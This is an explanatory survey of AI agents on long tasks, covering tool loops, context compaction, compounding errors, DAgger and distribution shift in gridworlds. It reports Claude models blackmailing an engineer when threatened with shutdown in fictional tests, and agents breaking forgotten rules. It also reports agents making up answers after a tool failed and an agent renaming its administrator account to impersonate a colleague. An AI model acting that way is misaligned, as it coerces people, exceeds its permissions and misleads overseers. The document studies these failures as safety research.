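# AI agents on long tasks: tool use, distribution shift and safety

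## What makes an agent different from a chat model

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through tools or a body, and observes the result. Most agents that companies deploy in 2026 run on large language models, as chat models do. A chat model returns text for a person to use as they choose, while in an agent some of the model's text takes the form of commands that the surrounding software executes. This software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, might edit a file, query a database or send an email, and it then feeds the result back to the model.

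An agent's safety is harder to establish than a chat model's, mainly because an agent changes its surroundings as it works. A small early mistake can put it in a situation that its developers never trained or tested it on, and this is more likely on long tasks. Long tasks are now common. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of Codex users gave the coding agent a task in May 2026 that would take a person over an hour. Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* describes a marketing company whose coding agents sometimes run unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours.

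Definitions of an agent vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower definition, in which the system receives a high-level goal, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, revises its plan based on the results, and continues until it finishes or meets a stopping condition. This definition also requires that humans check in much less often than the system acts.

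### The loop, with one example

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) writes the agent loop out as an algorithm, with Codex as its main reference. The scaffold starts with standing instructions and a list of tools, adds the user's message, and sends all of it to the model. The model returns text and sometimes requests to use tools. The scaffold runs those tools, appends the results, and calls the model again. When a response contains no tool request, the scaffold shows it to the user and waits for the next message. A single message can trigger dozens of these passes. Across them, the model typically alternates written reasoning with actions, a pattern that goes back to a method called ReAct.

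For a concrete case, take the shop that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built to test customer-service agents. Its database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The shop's policy allows only one change to a pending order and requires the customer's confirmation. Suppose a customer writes that a pending order contains the wrong water bottle. A run that goes well might look like this:

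1. The agent calls a lookup tool, which returns the order: a blue steel bottle and an office chair, status pending.
2. It looks up the other versions of the bottle and finds the one the customer wants.
3. Since the policy allows one change, it asks whether anything else in the order is wrong. The customer mentions the chair.
4. The plan now covers both items. The agent looks up the chair, states the price difference and asks for confirmation.
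5. The customer agrees, and the agent calls the tool that writes the change to the database.
6. It compares the updated order with the request, reports back and stops.

An agent that skips step 3 and submits only the bottle uses up the only permitted change. It can then no longer submit the chair, however well it reasons at the next step.

A chat model could make the same omission if a shop employee asked it how to correct the order, but the mistake would have no effect until somebody acted on it. To make the correction, the employee would open the record, see the chair and perhaps remember the rule.

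### States, observations and policies

Researchers usually describe this interaction as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, and "partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state. The notation is short:

- The state $s_t$ is everything true of the environment at step $t$. For the shop, *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) spells this out as the full database together with the customer's identity, preferences and progress through the conversation.
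- The action $a_t$ is a tool call or a message to the customer.
- The observation $o_t$ is what comes back: a record, an error, a reply.
- The history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, o_t)$ collects everything so far.
- The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history.
- The trajectory is the complete sequence from one run, and the horizon $T$ is the number of steps in it.

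After each action, the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and emits a new observation, which can contain far less information than the state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent in a company's digital workspace, where the state may consist of millions of files, service settings and logs, and the observation may be a message that an update succeeded.

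The scaffold also shapes the policy, so the same model in two scaffolds is, for practical purposes, two agents. *HarnessBridge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model works from whatever version of the history the scaffold assembles, and that only the actions the scaffold dispatches reach the environment.

### What drops out of view in a long run

A language model can accept only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, called its context window, and long runs exceed this limit. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run of about 25 hours that used about 13 million tokens, with a model whose window holds 400,000. When the history approaches the limit, the scaffold typically prompts the model to summarize its work, then replaces the older material in the context with the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The full transcript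 may remain on disk, but later steps work from the summary, and each new summary builds on the last. Summarizing the whole history again for every query would be too slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing a history of 800,000 tokens would cost 13 dollars and take about 26 minutes.

Summaries lose some kinds of information far more readily than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined runs of agents rebuilding existing programs under three anti-cheating rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules and the tenth dropped about two, even though the scaffold's prompt explicitly instructed the model to retain constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

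This loss barely shows in benchmark scores. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens, compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to the score, plausibly because an agent can re-read its own files to see what it has built. It can't recover a rule that way if the rule appeared only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, but around 36% of the instructions about how to work or what to leave alone.

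*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether losing a rule changes an agent's behaviour. The rebuilding runs can't show this, because the cheating in them began before the first summary. Each of Chen's episodes set a rule, such as a ban on email to outside addresses, followed it with a stretch of harmless work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke it. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30%. When Chen deleted the rule from the summary by hand for one model, that model broke it 60% of the time, and restoring the rule brought violations back to zero.

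Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the 30% is a poor guide to rates in real products, but the deletion experiment is strong evidence for the mechanism. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number, which models tend to respect without a reminder.

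*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that even recent events that should have changed an agent's plan had a weaker or distorted effect on its next action once they had been summarized.

### Four differences that matter for safety

An agent's tool call directly changes the environment from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, whereas a chat model's answer changes the environment only when a person acts on it. If an agent shipping orders confuses two customers, somebody receives the wrong parcel.

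Some effects cannot be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. Restoring it can also do harm, since an old copy of a file erases whatever a colleague has added since the backup was made. The paper's draft ratings place 115 of 536 tools in the least reversible class.

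Irreversible actions seem to be rare in actual use. Anthropic had its model Claude classify nearly a million tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But that rate is per call, so if a long run matched the average, about four of every 500 calls would be irreversible.

The agent's own actions select its later inputs. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph receives the same next photograph regardless. For an agent, the probability of arriving at a particular history is

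$$P_\pi(h_{t+1}) = P_\pi(h_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The formula for an agent's inputs includes its own policy $\pi$, so a slightly different policy leads the agent into different situations. The difference can grow with every step, which is the starting point for the 2010 compounding-error bound.

People don't review every step an agent takes. In Anthropic's data, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, partly because approving every action becomes impractical as the number of actions grows. New users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so Anthropic interprets the trend as a change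 in how people supervise. That seems fair for sessions with a person at the keyboard, but it gives little reassurance about a two-day run that continues overnight.

Checking the result afterwards is only a partial substitute. The shop test compares the final database with the correct one and looks for the required information in the agent's replies, so an agent can pass without asking the customer for confirmation, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

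### Where distribution shift comes from

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that developers trained or tested an agent on and those it meets in use. In an agent, a shift can enter at any point of the loop and then spread. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, note that a single altered observation becomes part of the history and so influences every later decision. They sort shifts into requests, tools, tool outputs and domain. *DIVE* (2026) cuts more finely and separates unfamiliar tools from unfamiliar combinations of tools. With the mechanisms that Syed and colleagues list, the sources come to six:

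- Changed requests. Customers describe the problem vaguely, bury it in irrelevant detail or leave out something essential.
- Changed tools. A developer renames a tool, alters what it does under the old name, or reverses the order in which two tools have to run.
- Changed outputs from tools. A lookup that used to return a record now returns an error, an empty value or a notice that the customer number is out of date.
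- A new domain. Requests, tools and outputs all change together, as when an agent that learned on address searches has to register hospital patients.
- Runs longer than those in training, with more history than any training example contained.
- The agent's own past actions, such as a half-finished edit or an outdated note in its memory. This source needs no change in the outside world at all.

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents several groups of tools that could do the same job, then switched which group was reliable in the middle of a session without telling them. Less capable models often didn't call the reliable group, while frontier models kept calling it along with the others.

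Moving from chat to tool use is a distribution shift. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the great majority of the data meant to instil good behaviour was ordinary chat without tools. In fictional tests where the models had tools and were threatened with shutdown, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this largely to how little of that training data involved tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chat-based training substantially reduced the behaviour, even though the tools were no help with the requests.

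Training on some kinds of chat data can still carry over to agent tasks. A set of conversations in which the model advised users on ethical dilemmas and explained its reasons worked as well as a set of agent scenarios 28 times larger, even though the conversations looked much less like the test.

### Three kinds of failure under shift

Suppose the shop's agent cancels an order that it should have changed. It may have lost a skill because a developer renamed the right tool and the agent could no longer operate it. It may have pursued the wrong goal with its skills intact, having learned in training to close cases quickly rather than to satisfy customers. Or it may have misjudged its situation and taken a live order for a test record. The customer sees the same cancellation in each case.

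Loss of skill is the easiest to measure. Lv and colleagues trained a small language model (7 billion parameters) on demonstrations of successful tool use. Its accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points when a familiar tool had the same name but a new description that forbade using it. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, led to a smaller drop on that test. Models trained with either method failed badly when the order of dependence between two tools was reversed.

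In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The clearest experiments on it come from simulated worlds, but the reinforcement-learning agents studied by Lv and colleagues may be a mild example. When an essential tool failed permanently, these agents acknowledged the failure in writing and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards that assumed every problem had a solution, so training favoured producing an answer over admitting there was none. One could also call this a missing skill, since nothing in training rewarded a refusal. The boundary between a missing skill and a wrong goal is often blurry.

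An agent can misjudge a situation even when its tools work correctly. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gives the example of an agent that had used a tool to make two directories identical. Its next task required copying a single configuration file, but it ran the full synchronization again. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a similar misjudgment led to the blackmail, with the model treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and falling back on how AIs behave in fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and training on stories about well-behaved AIs helped. These results fit their explanation but don't rule out others.

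Fixing one kind of failure can do little to fix another. Lv and colleagues added examples of recovery from unexpected tool outputs to the demonstrations. This cut the accuracy loss from 45 points to 3 on tasks where the environment redirected the agent to a new tool, but the agent still declined impossible tasks less than 2% of the time. When the added examples instead showed fatal errors followed by a refusal, the agent declined impossible tasks 99% of the time, but the accuracy loss on the redirected tasks fell only to 37 points.

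## How small errors compound when actions choose what comes next (from 2010)

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy an expert. For example, an engineer might record what a skilled driver sees and does, then train a model to predict the driver's steering from the camera image, much as one would train a model to label photographs. Researchers call this simplest version behaviour cloning. Language models begin in a similar way, learning in pretraining to predict the next word of a human text from the words the human wrote before it.

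A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded image shows the road from there. If the learner steers a little too far to the left, the next image shows the road from beside the kerb. The driver never went there, so the recordings don't show how to get back. The learner will probably steer worse there than in the middle of the lane, and it may drift further. A test on held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the problem, because they show the same driver in the same part of the lane.

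*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the penalty from compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

### The quadratic bound

Let $T$ be the horizon, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$ and the learner's is $\hat\pi$. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often the learner picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

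$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

The reasoning goes as follows:

1. While the learner has matched the expert at every step, it is in a state that the expert could have reached, so its chance of a mistake at the next step is about $\epsilon$.
2. The chance that it has made at least one mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most about $t\epsilon$.
3. After a mistake the learner may be in a state that the expert never visits, and $\epsilon$ gives no information about how it behaves there. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, where the expert would have paid nothing.
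4. The extra cost at step $t$ is then at most about $t\epsilon$. Adding this up over the run gives $\epsilon(1 + 2 + \cdots + T)$, or roughly $\epsilon T^2/2$.

The online tutorial *Behavioral Cloning and Imitation Learning* derives the bound with nearly the same sum, which assumes that mistakes are equally likely at every step. The theorem also covers a learner whose mistakes all fall on the first step, where each one spoils the whole run, so its bound is about twice the sum.

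Suppose a task has $T = 100$ steps and the learner has a probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ of making a mistake at each one. If each mistake lost one step and the learner then carried on normally, it would lose $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$ steps per run on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses about 5 steps on average, or fifty times as many. About 90% of runs contain no mistake, and the other 10% lose half their steps on average. If those runs all went wrong on the first step, the average loss across all runs would be about 10 steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps nearly quadruples the average loss, from about 5 steps to about 19.

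Errors do compound this badly on some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time has only its own previous output. With the numbers above, Kääriäinen's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes. The bound describes a worst case, though, and a learner that tends to drift back to the middle of the lane accumulates far less error.

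### DAgger

The obvious remedy is to show the learner what to do beside the kerb. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed two methods that let the learner's own behaviour influence which states it trains on, but one needed a separate policy for every time step and the other produced a random mixture of policies, some worse than others. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, produces a single policy:

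1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and save every state that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these labelled states to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

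The expert can also stay in control part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learned policy full control after the first round often worked best. DAgger outperformed the earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

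Its guarantee depends on a quantity $u$: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For any policy with error rate $\epsilon$ on the states that *it* visits,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

To see why, suppose the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the outcome only if the two disagree at that step, and then worsens it by at most $u$. Moving it from the start of the run to the end therefore worsens the outcome by at most $u$ times the expected number of disagreements, which is $T\epsilon$. DAgger finds a policy that meets this bound, plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, provided that some policy the learner can represent fits all the collected labels well.

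If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound is linear in $T$. With $u = 5$ and the earlier numbers, the extra cost is at most 0.5. But if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. The shop agent makes this kind of error when it submits only the water bottle and uses up the one permitted change. Even if an expert labels every later state perfectly, the customer won't get the right chair. So DAgger needs a task that allows recovery from mistakes, and an expert who can give the right action in states the expert would have avoided. For an agent that writes software for two days, having a person label every step would be very expensive. Reinforcement learning also trains on states that the learner's own actions produce, but it uses a reward instead of an expert's labels.

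### When plain imitation is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that behaviour cloning is better suited to long tasks than many researchers had for years inferred from the quadratic bound.

Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set of $|\Pi|$ deterministic policies that includes the expert's, and finds one that matches the expert at every step of $n$ complete demonstrations. A policy that departs from the expert in much more than $\log|\Pi|/n$ of runs would almost certainly have contradicted at least one demonstration. So the chance of any departure in a new run is at most about $\log|\Pi|/n$, regardless of the run's length $T$. Even if a departure ruins the entire run, the extra cost is at most about $T\log|\Pi|/n$, which is linear in $T$.

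The 2010 theorem still holds, since it takes the error rate per step, $\epsilon$, as given. But holding $\epsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows means assuming that the learner gains nothing from the extra labelled steps in longer demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra extended the result to much larger classes of policies, including neural networks, trained with the logarithmic loss that language models also use. They also proved that interactive methods such as DAgger can't do better without further assumptions about the policies. In experiments on two environments, the gap between the learner and the expert didn't grow with the horizon, and in an Atari game it shrank slightly.

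The main condition is that the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. It may not be able to if the expert relies on something the learner can't observe, such as a phone call with the customer. Continuous actions are also hard, because a learner never reproduces a steering angle exactly. In some stable physical systems with smooth experts, the ratio of a smooth deterministic imitator's execution error to its training error grows exponentially with the horizon.

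### Does $p^T$ rule out long tasks?

A cruder argument about compounding became popular in debates over language models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used it in 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed. PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar* quotes the formula from his slides, in which an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$ if each token has a chance $e$ of leaving the set of correct answers, "assuming independence of errors". The equivalent claim for agents is that a task of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $p^T$ if each step is correct with probability $p$. At $p = 0.99$, the success rate falls below half at 69 steps.

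Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula around. Under the same assumptions, the longest task that a model completes with probability $s$ is

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, a step accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps, 99.5% gives 138, and 99.9% gives 693. Halving the error rate doubles the length, so an accuracy gain that looks trivial on a short test can matter a lot on a long task. So the exponential growth in time horizons that the evaluation group METR has measured is compatible with ever smaller gains in step accuracy.

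The formula assumes that errors are independent and unrecoverable, and both assumptions describe agents poorly. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) writes that the algebra is fine, but whether the assumptions hold in real systems needs testing.

Agents can recover from many errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. Without help, agents fixed 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although the slowest took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Even agents that repaired none of their errors completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with 60.0% for agents that repaired all of them.

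If an agent repairs a constant fraction of its errors, its chance of success still decays exponentially with the number of steps, but more slowly. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong and the agent repairs 54.8% of those errors, so that about 0.45% of steps leave lasting damage. If any such damage makes the run fail, half of all runs would get through about 153 steps, compared with 69 without repair. An agent that has to work for thousands of steps needs either a much lower error rate or a much higher repair rate.

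Small models may be poor at recovering from their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on two tests of multi-turn tool use. The model recovered from only 18.7% of its erroneous steps, and it corrected all its errors in 14.2% of the runs that contained any.

Repair also depends on feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning when they rely only on their own judgment, and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses the hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to find unaided. Claude Sonnet 4.5's higher repair rate doesn't refute this, because a desktop agent gets a new screenshot after each action and can often see that a click went wrong.

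An agent may not use the evidence it has. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

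Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, long before any visible symptom. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on that evidence. These figures come only from failed runs, so they can't show how often agents recover in general. They suggest that errors often go uncorrected for reasons other than missing information.

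The independence assumption can make the predicted share of error-free runs too high or too low. Suppose half the runs have an error rate of 2% per step and the other half have a rate of zero, for an average of 1%. After 100 steps, about 57% of runs are free of errors, compared with 37% if every run had the same 1% rate. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of failure at the next step for runs that have not yet failed, falls over time as the runs with the 2% rate fail.

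Dependence can also make long tasks harder than $p^T$ predicts. *R-Horizon* (2025) chained separate problems so that later ones relied on earlier answers, then compared reasoning models' accuracy with the accuracy implied by their results on the individual problems. The models fell further below the implied accuracy as the number of problems grew. They made mistakes within individual problems more often than in the links between them, which caused relatively few of the errors. They also frequently stopped before answering every problem.

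### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when no planning or knowledge is needed. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

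Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the decline wasn't just the first wrong total carrying forward. Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it might have been the cause. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history before turn 100 so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers.

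Both causes were real. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame this and were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that this happens because a language model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after a string of wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely. If they are right, a model might also tend to continue a harmful plan when its history contains the first steps.

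The running total is an artificial task that a short program would do perfectly. Sinha and colleagues also read failures that other researchers had annotated on three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which poses research questions, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. These are rough estimates, since it is often unclear which steps in such tasks count as wrong.

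### What reasoning models changed

Models that reason at length before answering did much better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the right answer rather than to continue the text. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models started fresh each turn, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

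Reasoning also let models do more in one go. When asked to add up the numbers for many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six words without written reasoning. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, step accuracy would be about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length.

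Later work suggests that thinking does not always fix self-conditioning. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check these, and asked for a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20%. On difficult problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on the same problems, but fell from 88% to 82% on the 2025 competition. Gemini 3 Pro also lost little accuracy.

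Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't solve the problem. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made after seeing the failed draft resembled it more closely than attempts made from scratch did. The results may differ from those of the running-total experiment because a model can easily ignore a wrong total from forty turns ago when adding the next number, whereas a failed attempt at the problem it is working on is much harder to set aside. An agent debugging a program has a context full of such failed attempts.

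Like errors, extra text in a long context can be harmful. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) inserted blocks of extra text while Qwen3 models kept a written counter, and reports that this damaged the counter far more than the processing of each new item.

A natural response is to remove old errors from the context. In the running-total task, showing the model only its most recent turns let it continue for longer. Asking it to recheck its total at every turn worked less well, because the checks used up the context window and contained errors of their own. But in that task, the latest total contains everything the model needs. An agent's past mistakes may also have changed a database or a file, and those changes remain after the scaffold deletes the mistakes from the history.

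Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, took 319 saved runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point. When they added a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, the models got 44% right, compared with 50% with the original history. The note and the rewrite also differ in other ways, such as who appears to be speaking, so the false history may not explain the whole gap between their effects.

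In a second experiment, after an agent tried to change a database, Pakhomov and colleagues showed the next model a message saying that the change had either succeeded or failed. When the change had not gone through, the success message cut the rate of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had gone through, the same message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

Such mismatches also arise without tampering. Of 1,074 original runs that agents had declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as successfully entered. The tool correctly confirmed that it had stored what the agent sent, but this gave the agent no reason to recheck the value.

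## Distribution shift becomes a safety problem in simulated worlds (2016–2022)

The imitation-learning theorems measure distribution shift as lost performance, as when the car ends up beside the kerb and steers badly there. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) raised the further worry that a system in this position may give no sign that anything is wrong. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed robustness to distribution shift as one of five research problems behind accidents with machine learning. They had seen the problem themselves in speech recognition, where a system trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy ones very badly, yet often reports high confidence in the wrong transcription.

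Misplaced confidence is dangerous because people and software use confidence to decide what to check. A medical classifier can refer uncertain scans to a doctor, but a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence goes unchecked. An agent can also act on its mistake. Amodei and colleagues imagined an agent that runs a power grid, wrongly concludes that a region is short of power, and overloads the grid by sending more. Learned safety checks can fail in the same way, since a check that a robot's route is clear depends on the accuracy of its vision system. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted systems in new conditions to perform well often and to recognize when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person.

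A partial remedy is to reweight the training examples. If the right answer to each input stays the same and only the frequencies change, developers can estimate performance in use by giving each example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0(x)$ is how often the input $x$ occurs in training and $p^*(x)$ is how often it occurs in use. Suppose noisy recordings make up 1% of a speech system's training data but half of what it receives in use. Each noisy recording then gets a weight of 50, and each clean one a weight of about 0.5. In a set of 10,000 recordings, 100 noisy ones determine half of the estimate, which makes it unreliable. If the set contains no noisy recordings, reweighting can't estimate performance on them. Amodei and colleagues add that developers can't test the assumption that the right answers stay the same, so the method itself may fail silently.

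"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated safe exploration as a separate problem from distribution shift. An exploring agent tries actions with unknown effects in order to learn. The paper's fictional cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Under distribution shift, the robot may not be experimenting. It might use a harsh cleaner in an office because the cleaner worked well on factory floors, or wash an office pet with soap because it has never seen a pet before. Restricting the robot's experiments wouldn't prevent these accidents, because the robot is applying what it has already learned.

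### A bridge that moves by one cell

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned both problems into small games. In each game, the agent moves one cell at a time on a board of at most 10 by 10 cells. In the lava world, it has to get past a lake of lava to reach a goal. Reaching the goal adds 50 points, each step subtracts 1 point, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent trains on a single layout, but at test time the "bridge" over the lava is one cell higher or lower.

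Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent reinforcement-learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. On the shifted layout, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C scored −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode and lost 100 points.

The single training layout was deliberate, because an agent that had practised on many lava worlds would find the test familiar. But with only one layout, an agent that memorizes a route gets as much reward in training as one that looks for the lava and avoids it. Leike and colleagues describe two ways an agent could pass the test, either by checking where the lava is at each step or by choosing the route that stays furthest from the lava in training, which leaves a margin for changes it can't foresee.

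Their safe-exploration game puts a robot on an island, where it breaks if it enters the water. The agent receives its distance from the water as extra information and is supposed to stay dry even while learning. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times.

Language models have since played the same games. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), untrained models had strongly negative scores in the lava world, so general knowledge about lava wasn't enough. Reinforcement learning steadily raised their scores in both training and validation. Training worked less well on the island. Smaller models learned to head for the water, apparently because entering it ends the episode, as reaching the goal does, and a short episode loses fewer points than a long, aimless one. A 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal in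 one training run but not reliably across runs. These models scored poorly even in training, so the island result is a failure to learn the task rather than a failure under distribution shift.

### Why agents trained in simulators, and in many copies

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, put the number of samples reinforcement learning needs at hundreds of thousands or millions, which could take thousands of hours to collect on a physical robot. The robot's early random actions can also damage it or its surroundings. In a simulator, a crash wastes only computing time, and the researcher can reset the world and try again. Amodei and colleagues recommended simulators for dangerous exploration for this reason, but expected that agents would always need some real-world practice because no simulator captures every complex situation.

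Simulators also make it easy to run many copies of an environment at once, which improves learning by making the training examples less alike. *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the standard way of training neural networks assumes independent examples, but a single agent's experiences are not independent. For example, thirty consecutive images of a car in the same bend are almost identical.

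In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2016) ran several agents in parallel, each in its own copy of the game, and all of them updated one shared set of parameters. In a racing game, one agent might be in a bend while another was on a straight, so the updates drew on more varied experience. Adding copies sped up training on five Atari games and, for some of the algorithms, also reduced the total play needed to reach a given score.

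Copies of one policy still tend to visit the same places. If a game gives its first reward only after a long series of correct moves, a thousand copies may all get stuck in the first room. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a method that saves promising places and continues from them:

1. Choose a promising cell, meaning a group of similar game states, from an archive of cells already reached.
2. Return to it. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), the standard method either restores the simulator's saved state or replays the actions that led there.
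3. Explore from that point with random actions for up to 100 frames, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and start again.

To see why returning helps so much, suppose progress requires ten correct choices in a row, with four options each. An agent that guesses from the start every time needs about a million attempts on average. An agent that saves its position after each correct choice and resumes from there needs about 40. The exploration phase in the *Go-Explore* experiments used no neural network.

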